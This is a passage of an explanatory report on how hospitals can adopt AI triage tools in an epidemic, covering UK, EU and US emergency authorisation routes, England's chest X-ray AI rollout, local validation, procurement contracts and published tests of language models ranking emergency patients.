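The MHRA has often extended its authorisations. The update log of the MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations* (2020) shows an extension to June 2023 for UnifAI, a COVID-19 test reader. It also shows an extension for CoverScan, imaging software whose authorisation number dates from December 2020. An infusion pump cable whose number dates from August 2022 received an extension to October 2025. None of the COVID-19 software named in the log is a hospital triage tool. Expired entries stay on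 the public list for only two months, so a hospital should keep its own copy of the authorisation and its end date.

### Article 59 and the AI Act in the European Union

Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority allow a specific device to be used before it has completed the normal assessment. The authority needs a justified request, and using the device must be in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. The EU brought this article into force in April 2020, a year before most of the regulation. The article still applies in Northern Ireland, where the MHRA uses it for exceptional use authorisations.

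An authorisation under Article 59 normally covers only the country whose authority issued it. In exceptional cases the European Commission can extend it to the whole Union for a limited period. The article does not set a minimum standard of evidence or a fixed expiry date for national authorisations, so a hospital has to look for both in the decision itself.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". AI can also count as high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. A triage product could therefore be high-risk under the Act even if it is a Class I device that its manufacturer declares compliant without a notified body.

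If a triage system is high-risk only because it is on the list, the Act lets the provider do the assessment itself, so a high-risk product has not necessarily been checked by an outsider. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A public hospital must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses a system on the list.

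Article 46 of the EU's AI Act lets a national authority allow a specific high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

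This exception will probably matter little for hospital triage. For medical devices, the Act as adopted allows only the exceptions in the device law itself, and the relevant one is Article 59. For triage software that is not a medical device, the provider can do the assessment itself, so Article 46 may save little time.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. A hospital buying in December 2026 should check the dates in the Act as amended, because the duties for emergency triage would already apply under the original timetable.

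### Speed against evidence

The arguments for emergency routes are shortages, delays in ordinary clearance and the lives at risk. If a company had applied for clearance in mid-March 2020 and the FDA had met its 90-day target, the answer would have come by mid-June, after the first wave had peaked in much of Europe and the north-eastern United States. At the 10-month average in the survey HHS cited, it would have come in January 2021, and either date would have been too late for patients who needed a decision in April 2020.

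Shortages are a better argument for relaxing the rules on ventilators than on software, since a manufacturer can copy software without limit. In 2020 hospitals lacked staff and quick test results. Software can help with those shortages only if it is accurate enough, which an emergency route does not fully establish. One advantage of software is that a manufacturer can often restore the old version quickly if the new one performs badly.

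The argument against temporary exceptions is that they stay in force after the evidence for them is out of date. The American imaging policy lasted just over three and a half years. A product altered in April 2020 could still have been on sale without a new review in autumn 2023, after vaccines had changed the patient population and rapid tests had changed the decision the product was meant to support. The British extensions and the January 2021 proposal also show how easily short exceptions can be prolonged.

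A long emergency exception can be reasonable if somebody keeps collecting evidence and has to decide whether to renew it. Britain's monthly reports and end dates require this, at least on paper, whereas the American imaging policy let companies change products without telling the FDA. A hospital can partly make up for such gaps by setting its own end date in the contract, after which the new use stops unless a named committee has seen results from the hospital's own patients and agreed to continue.

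| Route | What was checked, and by whom | Expiry | Left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US imaging policy, 2020 | The manufacturer validated its own change. The FDA had checked only the earlier version | After November 7, 2023, though relabelled products could stay in use | Find out what changed, test it locally, keep a list of altered products |
| US emergency use authorisation | The FDA weighed benefits against risks and asked whether the product may be effective | When the FDA ends it, after notice | Compare the letter with the planned use, test locally, watch for the notice |
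| US decision-support software outside device law | Nobody at the FDA | None | Ask how it meets each condition, check all the evidence, test locally |
| British exceptional use authorisation | MHRA assessors reviewed technical and clinical evidence | The date in the authorisation, often extended | Ask for the evidence and monthly reports, test locally, plan for withdrawal |
| Limited change to a marked product in Britain | The manufacturer assessed the risk | None of its own | Ask for the risk assessment, test in the new setting |
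| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 59 | The national authority, with no minimum standard of evidence in the article | Set in the decision, if at all | Read the decision, confirm that it covers the country, test locally |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | The national authority, against the Act's technical requirements | When the assessment is complete | Check which dates apply, assign trained staff, monitor, keep logs |

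## Who checks the product: technical staff and the English chest-imaging AI rollout

Whichever legal route a product takes to market, the hospital still has to check whether it works with its own scanners, computers and patients. That requires staff with the right skills, and a hospital cannot hire or train them in the first week of an epidemic. The work is slow even without a pandemic. NHS England's programme to put AI into chest imaging, which began in 2023, had national funding and used products that already had regulatory approval, but it still ran many months late.

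### A programme that ran late

The AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, regional groups of hospitals that cooperate on radiology. The money was for software that reads chest X-rays or CT scans, mainly to speed up lung cancer diagnosis. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the NHS bodies that run general hospitals, although NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* puts the number at 64. The funding averaged roughly £320,000 per trust.

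A team led by University College London studied the buying and preparation between March and September 2024. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 51 interviews, 166 documents and observation of 57 meetings and other activities. The study covered 10 of the 12 networks and looked closely at six trusts in three of them. Of the two networks that stayed out, one had joined the programme late and the other was having serious difficulties, so the study may make the rollout look a little smoother than it was.

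NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the software in December. The three networks the team studied closely fell far behind this schedule.

| Contract signed | Months late | Trusts went live |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 4 | September to December 2024 |
| May 2024 | 6 | July to December 2024 |
| September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 |

Of the programme's 66 trusts, 24 were using the software in November 2024 and 43 in June 2025. The other 23, about a third, were still not using it a year and a half after contracting should have finished.

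Bidding caused some of the trouble. Each network received between four and nine bids, and the panels that scored them struggled with long and sometimes very technical paperwork. Several panel members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. Few bids explained how the software would connect to the hospitals' existing computers. Losing suppliers then asked for feedback, complained of bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts, so in some networks every trust had to complete its own contract.

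After that, staff had to connect the software to each trust's image archive and radiology reporting system. These systems differed between trusts, so staff often had to repeat the work. Many trusts would not accept safety and data-protection forms in another trust's format, and some of the committees that approved the forms rarely met. The clinicians whose help the projects needed were busy, especially in winter. Some senior doctors worried about who would be accountable if the software missed something, and the training did not resolve this concern.

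### What each specialist can find

Imaging IT staff can find X-rays that never reached the software by comparing the number of images sent with the number of results returned. A radiologist judging whether the software has marked the right part of an X-ray, or a buyer comparing prices, is unlikely to notice such gaps. In San Diego in 2020, the pneumonia model produced results for 1,855 of 1,960 X-rays, so about one in 19 had no result.

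England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both require a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and what will reduce each risk, and a safety case, which sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable. Both also require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing such risks. A manufacturer can write "staff may rely too much on a low score" in its log, but only the hospital knows whether a junior doctor will see that score at night before a radiologist has read the image.

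During one trust's hazard review, staff asked how to make sure that people were trained before they used the tool, because the trust could not set access for each person. They chose to keep a training log for the imaging department. They also recognised that a log would be much harder to rely on in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the staff change more often. Hospitals would want a triage tool in the emergency department during an epidemic, and Bolton used one there in 2020.

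In the English programme, staff were supposed to read the image themselves before opening the software's result. That rule protects against a doctor agreeing with the software too readily, but not against the software putting patients in the wrong order. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 10 networks planned to use the software to decide which patients or scans came first. If it wrongly ranks a patient low, nobody can correct the mistake until a radiologist reaches that image. A safety officer should record this as a separate hazard and ask for a maximum waiting time for low-ranked images.

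Medical physicists monitor the performance of imaging equipment and advise on radiation doses. In a surge, a hospital may borrow portable X-ray machines or change its exposure settings. The resulting images may look normal to a doctor but differ from those the manufacturer used to train the software. A physicist can check for differences by imaging standard test objects and by comparing results from each machine. If using the software will lead to more people having CT scans, the physicist can also estimate the extra radiation.

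A data scientist's main job is to find out how accurate the tool is locally and how each threshold would affect the hospital. Ramsay and colleagues expected hospitals to adjust thresholds early on to control demand for further scans. That is sensible, but it also changes how many patients the tool misses, so somebody has to work out the effect on both scans and missed patients first. Otherwise, a department short of CT slots may reduce its workload by missing more disease without knowing it.

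Security staff ask how the supplier connects to the hospital's network, and what an intruder could reach through the same connection. Data protection staff ask which images and records leave the building, and whether the supplier may use them to train later products.

| Specialist | One question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Can this person stop the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety officer | What happens to a patient when the tool is wrong, late or switched off? | The manufacturer's safety case and the hospital's own hazard log | Can refuse to approve the safety case, which should stop the tool going live |
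| Imaging IT manager | Does every eligible image get a result, on the right patient's record and in time? | A count of images sent and results returned, including awkward test cases | Has no formal veto, but nobody can connect the tool without this team |
| Medical physicist | Do our machines and settings produce images the tool can handle? | Test images and results from each machine | Usually advises only |
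| Data scientist | How many patients will the tool miss and wrongly flag here? | Local validation, with margins of error and results by ward and machine | Only if the hospital gives this person a vote |
| Security lead | Who can enter our network through this product? | A network diagram, a recent security test and a list of remote accounts | Can usually refuse the connection, though an executive may overrule |
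| Data protection officer | Which data leave, for what purpose, and for how long? | A data protection impact assessment and the contract | Advises by law, while the hospital decides. It must consult the regulator if a high risk remains |

The last column describes common practice, and hospitals vary. The data scientist has the weakest position, although accuracy was the main issue in most of the COVID-19 cases. A hospital can fix this with a simple rule that no triage tool goes live without a signed local result. At Michigan, nurses' complaints about the sepsis alerts led to a pause because a committee had the power to order one.

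Little direct evidence shows how much difference most of these specialists make. The English team interviewed nine radiologists, five radiographers, three image-archive staff and one data analyst, but listed no clinical safety officer, medical physicist, or security or data protection specialist among its interviewees. Nobody has compared hospitals that had these specialists with hospitals that did not, so the argument for including them is based mainly on the faults they can find.

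### A local test at East Kent Hospitals

East Kent Hospitals, a trust in south-east England, tested qXR, the product Bolton had used, on its own past X-rays before putting it into service. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* (Blake, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. Its authors came from both the trust and Qure.ai, which published the results on its website.

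The team tested the software on 1,040 chest X-rays of patients from family doctors, the emergency department, wards and outpatient clinics. It compared the software's answers with the agreed judgement of two senior radiologists on which images were normal. The software's sensitivity for abnormal images was 99.7% and its specificity was 67.4%. The team found no statistically significant difference between care settings, age groups, men and women, or makes of X-ray machine.

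Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays waiting and 400 of them are abnormal. At East Kent's rates, the software would flag 399 of the abnormal ones and 196 of the 600 normal ones. This would help a department with a backlog, because radiologists could leave the other 405 until later, and only one of those would be abnormal.

The comparison between groups of patients can't show whether the software misses more abnormal X-rays on one make of machine than on another. A sensitivity of 99.7% means that it missed at most three in the whole test, which is far too few to compare. The comparison is probably more useful for false alarms, because there were more of them.

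If the team dropped the images on which the two senior radiologists disagreed, the software had an easier test than it would face in practice, because those images are usually the hard ones. A buyer should ask how many images a study left out and why.

For a new infection, the bigger problem is that an abnormal X-ray does not show who is infectious. In the COVID-19 study mentioned in connection with Bolton, 31% of patients had normal X-rays. If East Kent's rates applied to 100 such patients, the software would flag about 79, including 10 with normal X-rays, and the other 21 infected people would not be flagged.

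East Kent's method is still worth copying, and it doesn't take long. At two minutes an image, each radiologist would need about 35 hours to read 1,040 X-rays. A hospital that cannot spare a week could test only specificity, using 200 X-rays that its radiologists have already reported as normal. This would require no new reading and would measure a specificity of about 67% to within six or seven percentage points.

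The hospital's own staff should choose the images and withhold the reference answers until the software has finished. The company can help with the installation and explain odd results. When company staff are among the authors, readers have to take more on trust, even if everyone behaved well.

### How many American hospitals test on their own patients

For a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues used US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, meaning that a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Healthcare Dive reported that testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to larger systems.

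News reports probably went too far in taking this to mean that the rest did no testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 63% had tested all or most for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost the same as Nong's figures. The shares that had tested at least a few were 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

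By 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% monitored all or most of them after launch. Differences between hospitals remained large.

| Tested or monitored all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
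| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Hospitals with the market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Hospitals with other record systems | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals made no progress on checking accuracy (44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024), while hospitals in systems rose from 66% to 76%. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. In an epidemic, many independent hospitals would be buying their first such tool with nobody on staff who had ever tested one.

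These figures may overstate how much local validation is done at hospitals in health systems. The survey asked whether anybody had evaluated the models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its parent had tested the model in a city 200 miles away. A test on 50 patients also counted the same as one on 50,000, and only about half of hospitals replied.

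Another 15% of hospitals said they did not know whether their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they had been tested for bias. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital. If that person does not know, a ward manager is unlikely to find out at the start of an outbreak.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggested that the reasons for skipping the tests include cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial reward and a belief that testing isn't required. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and IT staff were the least often named, at 41%. Several reviewers can catch more faults than one, but each can assume that another has done the test.

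The 2025 survey covers more kinds of AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Of the hospitals using it for images, 73% relied only on sources other than their record-system supplier. The published results do not cover local testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept up with use.

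### Does specialist review cause the delay?

Some people who run AI programmes see small local trials as the obstacle. According to KPMG's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, said the fund was designed from the start to avoid them and put AI straight into everyday care. He has a point, because if each of 66 trusts runs its own trial, with its own forms and measure of success, those running the programme learn little and patients wait.

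The English dates do not support blaming the technical checks for most of the delay. Trusts did most of their safety and integration work after the contracts were signed, and the contracts were already four to 10 months late. In the three closely studied networks, the first trusts went live two, four and six months after signing. NHS England had allowed one month, which was never realistic for connecting new software to several hospitals' computers.

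Some of the delay after signing came from waiting for reviewers. In one case, a trust's clinical safety officer did the usual review of the hazard documents in an extended project meeting instead of waiting for the next committee, which sped up approval.

In trusts without a dedicated project manager, clinicians or IT staff did the job alongside their normal work. Kevin Herbert, a health economist on the evaluation, said in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) that this also delayed the launch in some places. In a pandemic, the same staff would be even busier.

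The evidence is limited because the team did not measure how many weeks each check took, and mostly interviewed people who did the work and had reason to want more help with it. Some checks probably took longer than they were worth, especially when trusts refused each other's forms. But the delays the team describes come mostly from contracts, committee dates, duplicated paperwork and a shortage of people, all of which a hospital can reduce without dropping any tests.

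Trusts had to supply figures from before the launch to receive programme funding, but seven of the 10 networks found this hard because the data sat in separate systems. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who worked on the evaluation, was surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the software and that this did not seem to affect which sites received funding.

That makes the UK government's claims hard to judge. In June 2026 it promised another £20 million to bring the tools to every English trust by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and reports that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight for the most complex cases before. Ramsay and colleagues point out that some hospitals were already cutting their backlogs through other changes before they switched on the AI, so a before-and-after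 comparison also includes the effects of those changes.

In a randomised trial at five English trusts, moving abnormal X-rays up the queue did not significantly shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, although radiologists reported on X-rays sooner (UCLH, 2026). The trial changed only the order in which X-rays were read, so patients still had to wait for the steps that followed. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* concludes that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors. The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%), and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of these.

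Buyers need to plan for the work that this much disagreement creates. A hospital with 800 chest X-rays a week would have about 240 disagreements, and somebody would have to decide which ones needed a second look. The trial does not rule out other uses for the tools, such as finding a misplaced feeding tube or helping an emergency doctor at night, but those uses need their own tests.

### What guidance lets a hospital shorten

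Under English rules, a hospital can shorten the buying more than the checking. The Procurement Act 2023 allows a public body to award a contract without competition in cases of extreme and unavoidable urgency. DCB0160 has no exemption for urgency, so the hospital still needs a hazard log and a safety case. Data protection law also requires an impact assessment before a high-risk use of patient data begins. These documents can be short, and staff can write them in days if the right people take part.

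A hospital can also do some of the checks before an emergency. For the chest-imaging programme, suppliers had to show that they met medical device, data protection and cyber-security requirements before they could bid. The NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria are a similar check, with one set of questions on clinical safety, data protection, security, links to other systems and ease of use. A supplier can answer these questions long before a hospital contacts it, but the answers don't show how accurate the tool is at a particular hospital.

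The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, was more cautious about chest X-ray software than NHS England. It reviewed software for suspected lung cancer in patients referred by family doctors and found too little evidence. In draft guidance from 2024, the Royal College of Radiologists reported NICE's advice that hospitals should pay for the software only from research or other non-core money, and that those already using it should do so within a proper evaluation. A special national fund arguably meets the funding condition, but given the trusts' trouble with data, it is doubtful that all of them met the evaluation condition.

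The main American guidance is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. They ask hospitals to set up governance, protect patient data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety problems and train staff. Hospitals can match their monitoring to the risk, which helps a small hospital with many low-risk tools. A triage tool is used close to decisions about patients, so this flexibility is little reason to check it less.

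Neither country's guidance gives a timetable for an epidemic, so a hospital has to write its own. It can reasonably drop the competition, the supplier presentations and most of the scoring, and replace monthly committees with one daily meeting. It should keep the hazard review, the connection test, an accuracy check on stored images and a way to switch the tool off. Detailed work on cost savings can wait until after the surge.

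Starting with fewer users is also a safe way to save time. Royal Surrey County Hospital began using its chest X-ray tool for family doctors' patients in September 2024 and extended it to the emergency department six months later, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*. In a crisis, a hospital might wait only a week, but that would still let staff find the simple faults before the busiest department depended on the tool.

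### Small hospitals and shared regional teams

A small hospital is unlikely to employ a data scientist or a medical physicist who knows about AI, and it may see too few patients to test a product precisely, so it makes sense for hospitals to share a team. The English networks shared the work in several ways. Some chose one lead trust to manage the contract, and the other trusts signed a memorandum agreeing to adopt it. One network already had the same imaging systems in all its trusts, so it didn't have to repeat the connection work. Another collected the evaluation data centrally so that individual trusts didn't have to.

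Every trust had to use the product its network had chosen, although some clinicians would have preferred a supplier they already knew. Changing systems in the middle of the project can also cause delays. One network used the programme to move its trusts onto a common image archive, which may help later but delayed the AI.

A shared test can also hide a problem at the smallest site. Suppose a network tests a tool on 1,000 normal X-rays, 50 of them from a small hospital with an old machine. If the specificity is 67% at the large hospitals but only 40% at the small one, the overall figure is still about 66%. Nobody would notice the problem unless the team reported each site separately. With only 50 images, the small hospital's figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is still precise enough to show a 27-point gap.

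It is probably best for the regional team to write the code, the hazard log template and the contract, and for each hospital to run the code on its own images and name its own safety officer. The M-CURES team worked in much the same way, sending code to hospitals instead of collecting their records. Trusts would have to agree in advance to accept one another's forms, which many in the English programme refused to do.

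### Conflicts of interest and the contract

People who understand medical AI well often have ties to the companies that sell it. Malik, who led the Bolton project, had done consultancy work for Qure.ai. Fergus Gleeson of the University of Oxford, one of two co-authors who provided clinical expertise for the English evaluation, declared shares in one company, Optellum, and was co-founder and chairman of another, RAIQC. He had also advised NICE on chest X-ray AI.

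Excluding everyone with such ties would leave some hospitals with no experts. A more practical rule is to have people declare their interests before they see the bids, and to bar anyone tied to a bidder from scoring the products or supplying the reference answers in a test, while still letting them explain how the technology works. In the English programme, panel members scored each bid on their own before discussing it, which helped where clinicians already had a favourite supplier.

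Suppliers also helped trusts plan the work, write documents and train staff. This is useful when a hospital is short of people, but suppliers have a reason to understate hazards, so a hospital employee should write the sections on what happens when the tool is wrong.

A contract can protect the hospital after the specialists have returned to their usual jobs. Audit rights should let the hospital export every score, with the time, software version and imaging machine, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Without this export, the tests in the table of specialists become slow or impossible. The hospital should also be free to share its results with other hospitals, because the supplier's other customers may soon encounter the same fault.

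The contract should require written notice of updates and forbid any change to the model or its threshold until the hospital has rerun its stored test images. A set of 200 images with known answers is enough to catch a large change within hours. If an emergency security fix has to go in sooner, the hospital can run the test the same day.

A contract's exit terms deserve more attention than they usually get. One site in the English programme had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, according to the Nuffield Trust interview. A hospital in that position needs to get its data back and return to its old way of prioritising X-rays immediately, so staff should practise working without the tool. The contract should set an end date for any emergency use and let the hospital leave without a penalty if the tool fails a local test.

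One hospital's contract cannot deal with the risk that everybody buys the same product. Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks that the English team studied, but only two won. Ramsay and colleagues report that six networks chose one, three chose the other, and one was still deciding. Having so few products makes training and comparison easier, but one bankruptcy, or one bad update during a winter surge, could affect most of those networks in the same week.

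## Language models asked to rank emergency patients

English trusts spent months on bids and contracts before they started using AI to read chest X-rays, but a nurse can paste six triage notes into a chatbot on a hospital computer and ask who should go first without any purchasing committee knowing. That makes general-purpose language models the easiest triage products to repurpose so far. Researchers published many tests of these models in 2025 and 2026, with headline results ranging from alarming to impressive. Some of the best-known results come from tests on very few kinds of patient.

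### Already on staff computers

Health facilities around the world use models such as GPT-4 to draft clinical notes and sort patient messages, according to MIT News. Staff can use the same model to rank emergency patients by pasting in a note. Epic's deterioration index could produce only one kind of number, and an X-ray reader cannot process a nurse's note, but a language model returns a fluent answer about any patient, including one with a disease that appeared after its training ended.

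Suppliers of general chatbots often do not list triage as an intended use, so the hospital has no stated patient population, user or minimum sensitivity to compare with its plans. Device law may cover some triage uses of chatbots, but quite possibly nobody has reviewed the model's use for ranking patients.

Hospitals still have good reasons to want a language model in an epidemic. In a 2024 study that Healthcare Dive summarised, a model with no special medical training picked the sicker of two emergency patients in 89% of pairs, about as often as a doctor did. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data and shifts in the patient population better than conventional machine learning did, but also found biases by sex and race. A hospital can also describe a new disease to a language model in a paragraph,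 instead of waiting for someone to retrain a conventional model on data from infected patients.

A model could make many errors and still be an improvement on nurses, who also make many. American emergency departments mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 departments, which compared each patient's level with the care they turned out to need. Staff had set the level too high in 28.9% of visits and too low in 3.3%. They had put only about two thirds of the patients who needed life-saving treatment into the most urgent group.

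### Why a free-text answer is harder to test

A conventional score always gives the same number for the same data. A hospital can run it once on 200 stored cases, and if a second run next month gives different results, something has changed. A language model builds its answer a piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the likely ones. It can therefore rate the same note level 2 in the morning and level 3 in the afternoon, even if nothing has changed.

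One run per case is too few to reliably catch a fault that appears only in some runs. Suppose a model gives a particular patient a dangerously low urgency level in one run out of ten. Five runs would miss the fault 59% of the time, and it would take 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

Someone also has to turn the model's text into a triage decision before anyone can count errors. "Should have prompt medical attention" could mean within ten minutes or tomorrow morning. Testers usually avoid this problem by making the model choose from a fixed list, but staff who type ordinary questions will be using the model differently.

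A language model also has no cut-off to adjust. If a scoring tool flags too many patients, the hospital can raise the cut-off from 60 to 65 and predict the effect from stored data. With a language model, the hospital has to rewrite the prompt (the written instructions that accompany the case) and run the cases again to find out how the answers change.

A "decision model" returns a probability for each of a fixed set of actions instead of text, so its output is easy to count. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares one with four language models on cases that reveal the patient's details in stages. At each stage the right answer is urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care or a request for more information. The decision model requested more information at only three of the 37 points where that was the right answer and where a nurse with the same details would have asked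 the patient another question.

### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested it between January 9 and 11, when it ran on GPT-5-mini. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to an emergency department.

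The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results and examination findings and one without. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether an added remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. That gave 960 responses. But only two of the 30 scenarios were clear emergencies: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses about those two conditions.

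| Scenario | Test results and findings included | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 under-triaged |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 under-triaged | 0 of 16 under-triaged |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection together | 0 of 64 under-triaged | 0 of 64 under-triaged |

The bottom row comes from an extra set of textbook emergencies. With those included, the service under-triaged 17% of emergency responses, and 28 of its 33 misses were the asthma attack. Both 52% and 17% depend on which conditions the team chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often the service would fail with real emergency patients. The firmer finding is that it recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but failed on a patient who was getting steadily worse. In a respiratory epidemic, many of the patients a hospital most needs to find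 will be deteriorating like that patient.

The responses also show that free text is hard to grade. One explanation of the asthma attack included the words "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment", but the option selected was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Another correctly included ketoacidosis as a possible diagnosis but had the same option selected. A reviewer who read only the explanations might have passed both.

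OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. That is a fair criticism of the method, because the model had to answer with a single letter from A to D even if it would normally ask questions first. But more questions would have added little to the fuller version of the asthma case, which already included low oxygen, a peak flow well below the patient's best and a carbon dioxide reading that pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The service still got 13 of 16 answers wrong on that version.

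A bigger limitation for hospitals is that the test was about whether somebody at home should come in. That suits a telephone line or website that sorts patients before they arrive, but "go to the emergency department" does not help a nurse decide who in the waiting room goes first.

### Newer models, and what each one treats as worse

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues ran newer models on the same cases. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, compared with 48% for ChatGPT Health, but their false-alarm rates were 12% to 28%, compared with about 10%. However, the emergencies in that analysis were the same 64 variants of asthma and ketoacidosis. When the team added the textbook emergencies and the borderline cases, the models' AUROCs fell from 0.95–0.99 to 0.88–0.94.

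Yamin and colleagues think ChatGPT Health's main weakness was its priorities, not its medical knowledge. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows how the model trades missed emergencies against false alarms.

If a patient has probability *p* of an emergency, and missing one is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, then the expected harm is *R* × *p* from keeping the patient at home and 1 − *p* from referring them. Referral is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *R*). If a miss is five times as bad, the model should refer anyone with at least a 17% chance of an emergency. The threshold falls to 9% if a miss is ten times as bad, and rises to 67% if it is only half as bad.

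When the prompt did not specify *R*, the values the team inferred from the answers varied widely between models, and between settings of the same model that allowed more or less reasoning. When the team stated a ratio of five or ten in the prompt, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to hospital without increasing unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely. The Claude models' answers shifted toward the stated ratio but not far enough, and those of some weaker configurations hardly changed.

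ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so priorities do not fully explain the misses. Hospitals still have to decide how many unnecessary urgent cases they would tolerate to avoid one missed emergency, and the answer may change when every bed is full. If they don't decide, they accept whatever trade-off the model happens to make.

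Other tests cover newer models or different patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* comes closest to the conditions of a respiratory epidemic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tests some of the newest models.

| Test | Models | Urgent cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | GPT-5-mini | 64 responses, two conditions | 48% sent to the emergency department |
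| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | The same 64 cases | 94% to 100% sent to the emergency department |
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk responses from each model | 8%, 16% and 22% under-triaged |
| Urology | Six, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 | 25 of 50 written cases | 89% correct across all cases |

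The respiratory results suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal. Grok 4.1 under-triaged nearly three times as many high-risk cases as ChatGPT-5.5, without producing fewer false alarms. The urology figure is less impressive than it looks because half the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests, so hospitals may no longer be using even the most recently tested versions.

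A cautious model can also look safer than it would be in a crowded department, where moving too many patients near the front of the queue does little to help the sickest. An article from INFORMS (2026), a society for operations researchers, proposes language-model triage for large crises. It reports that a model chose the exact ESI level in 56% of cases, against 59% for humans, and under-triaged 2%. If both figures describe the same cases, the model over-triaged about 42%, well above the 28.9% in the audit of real visits.

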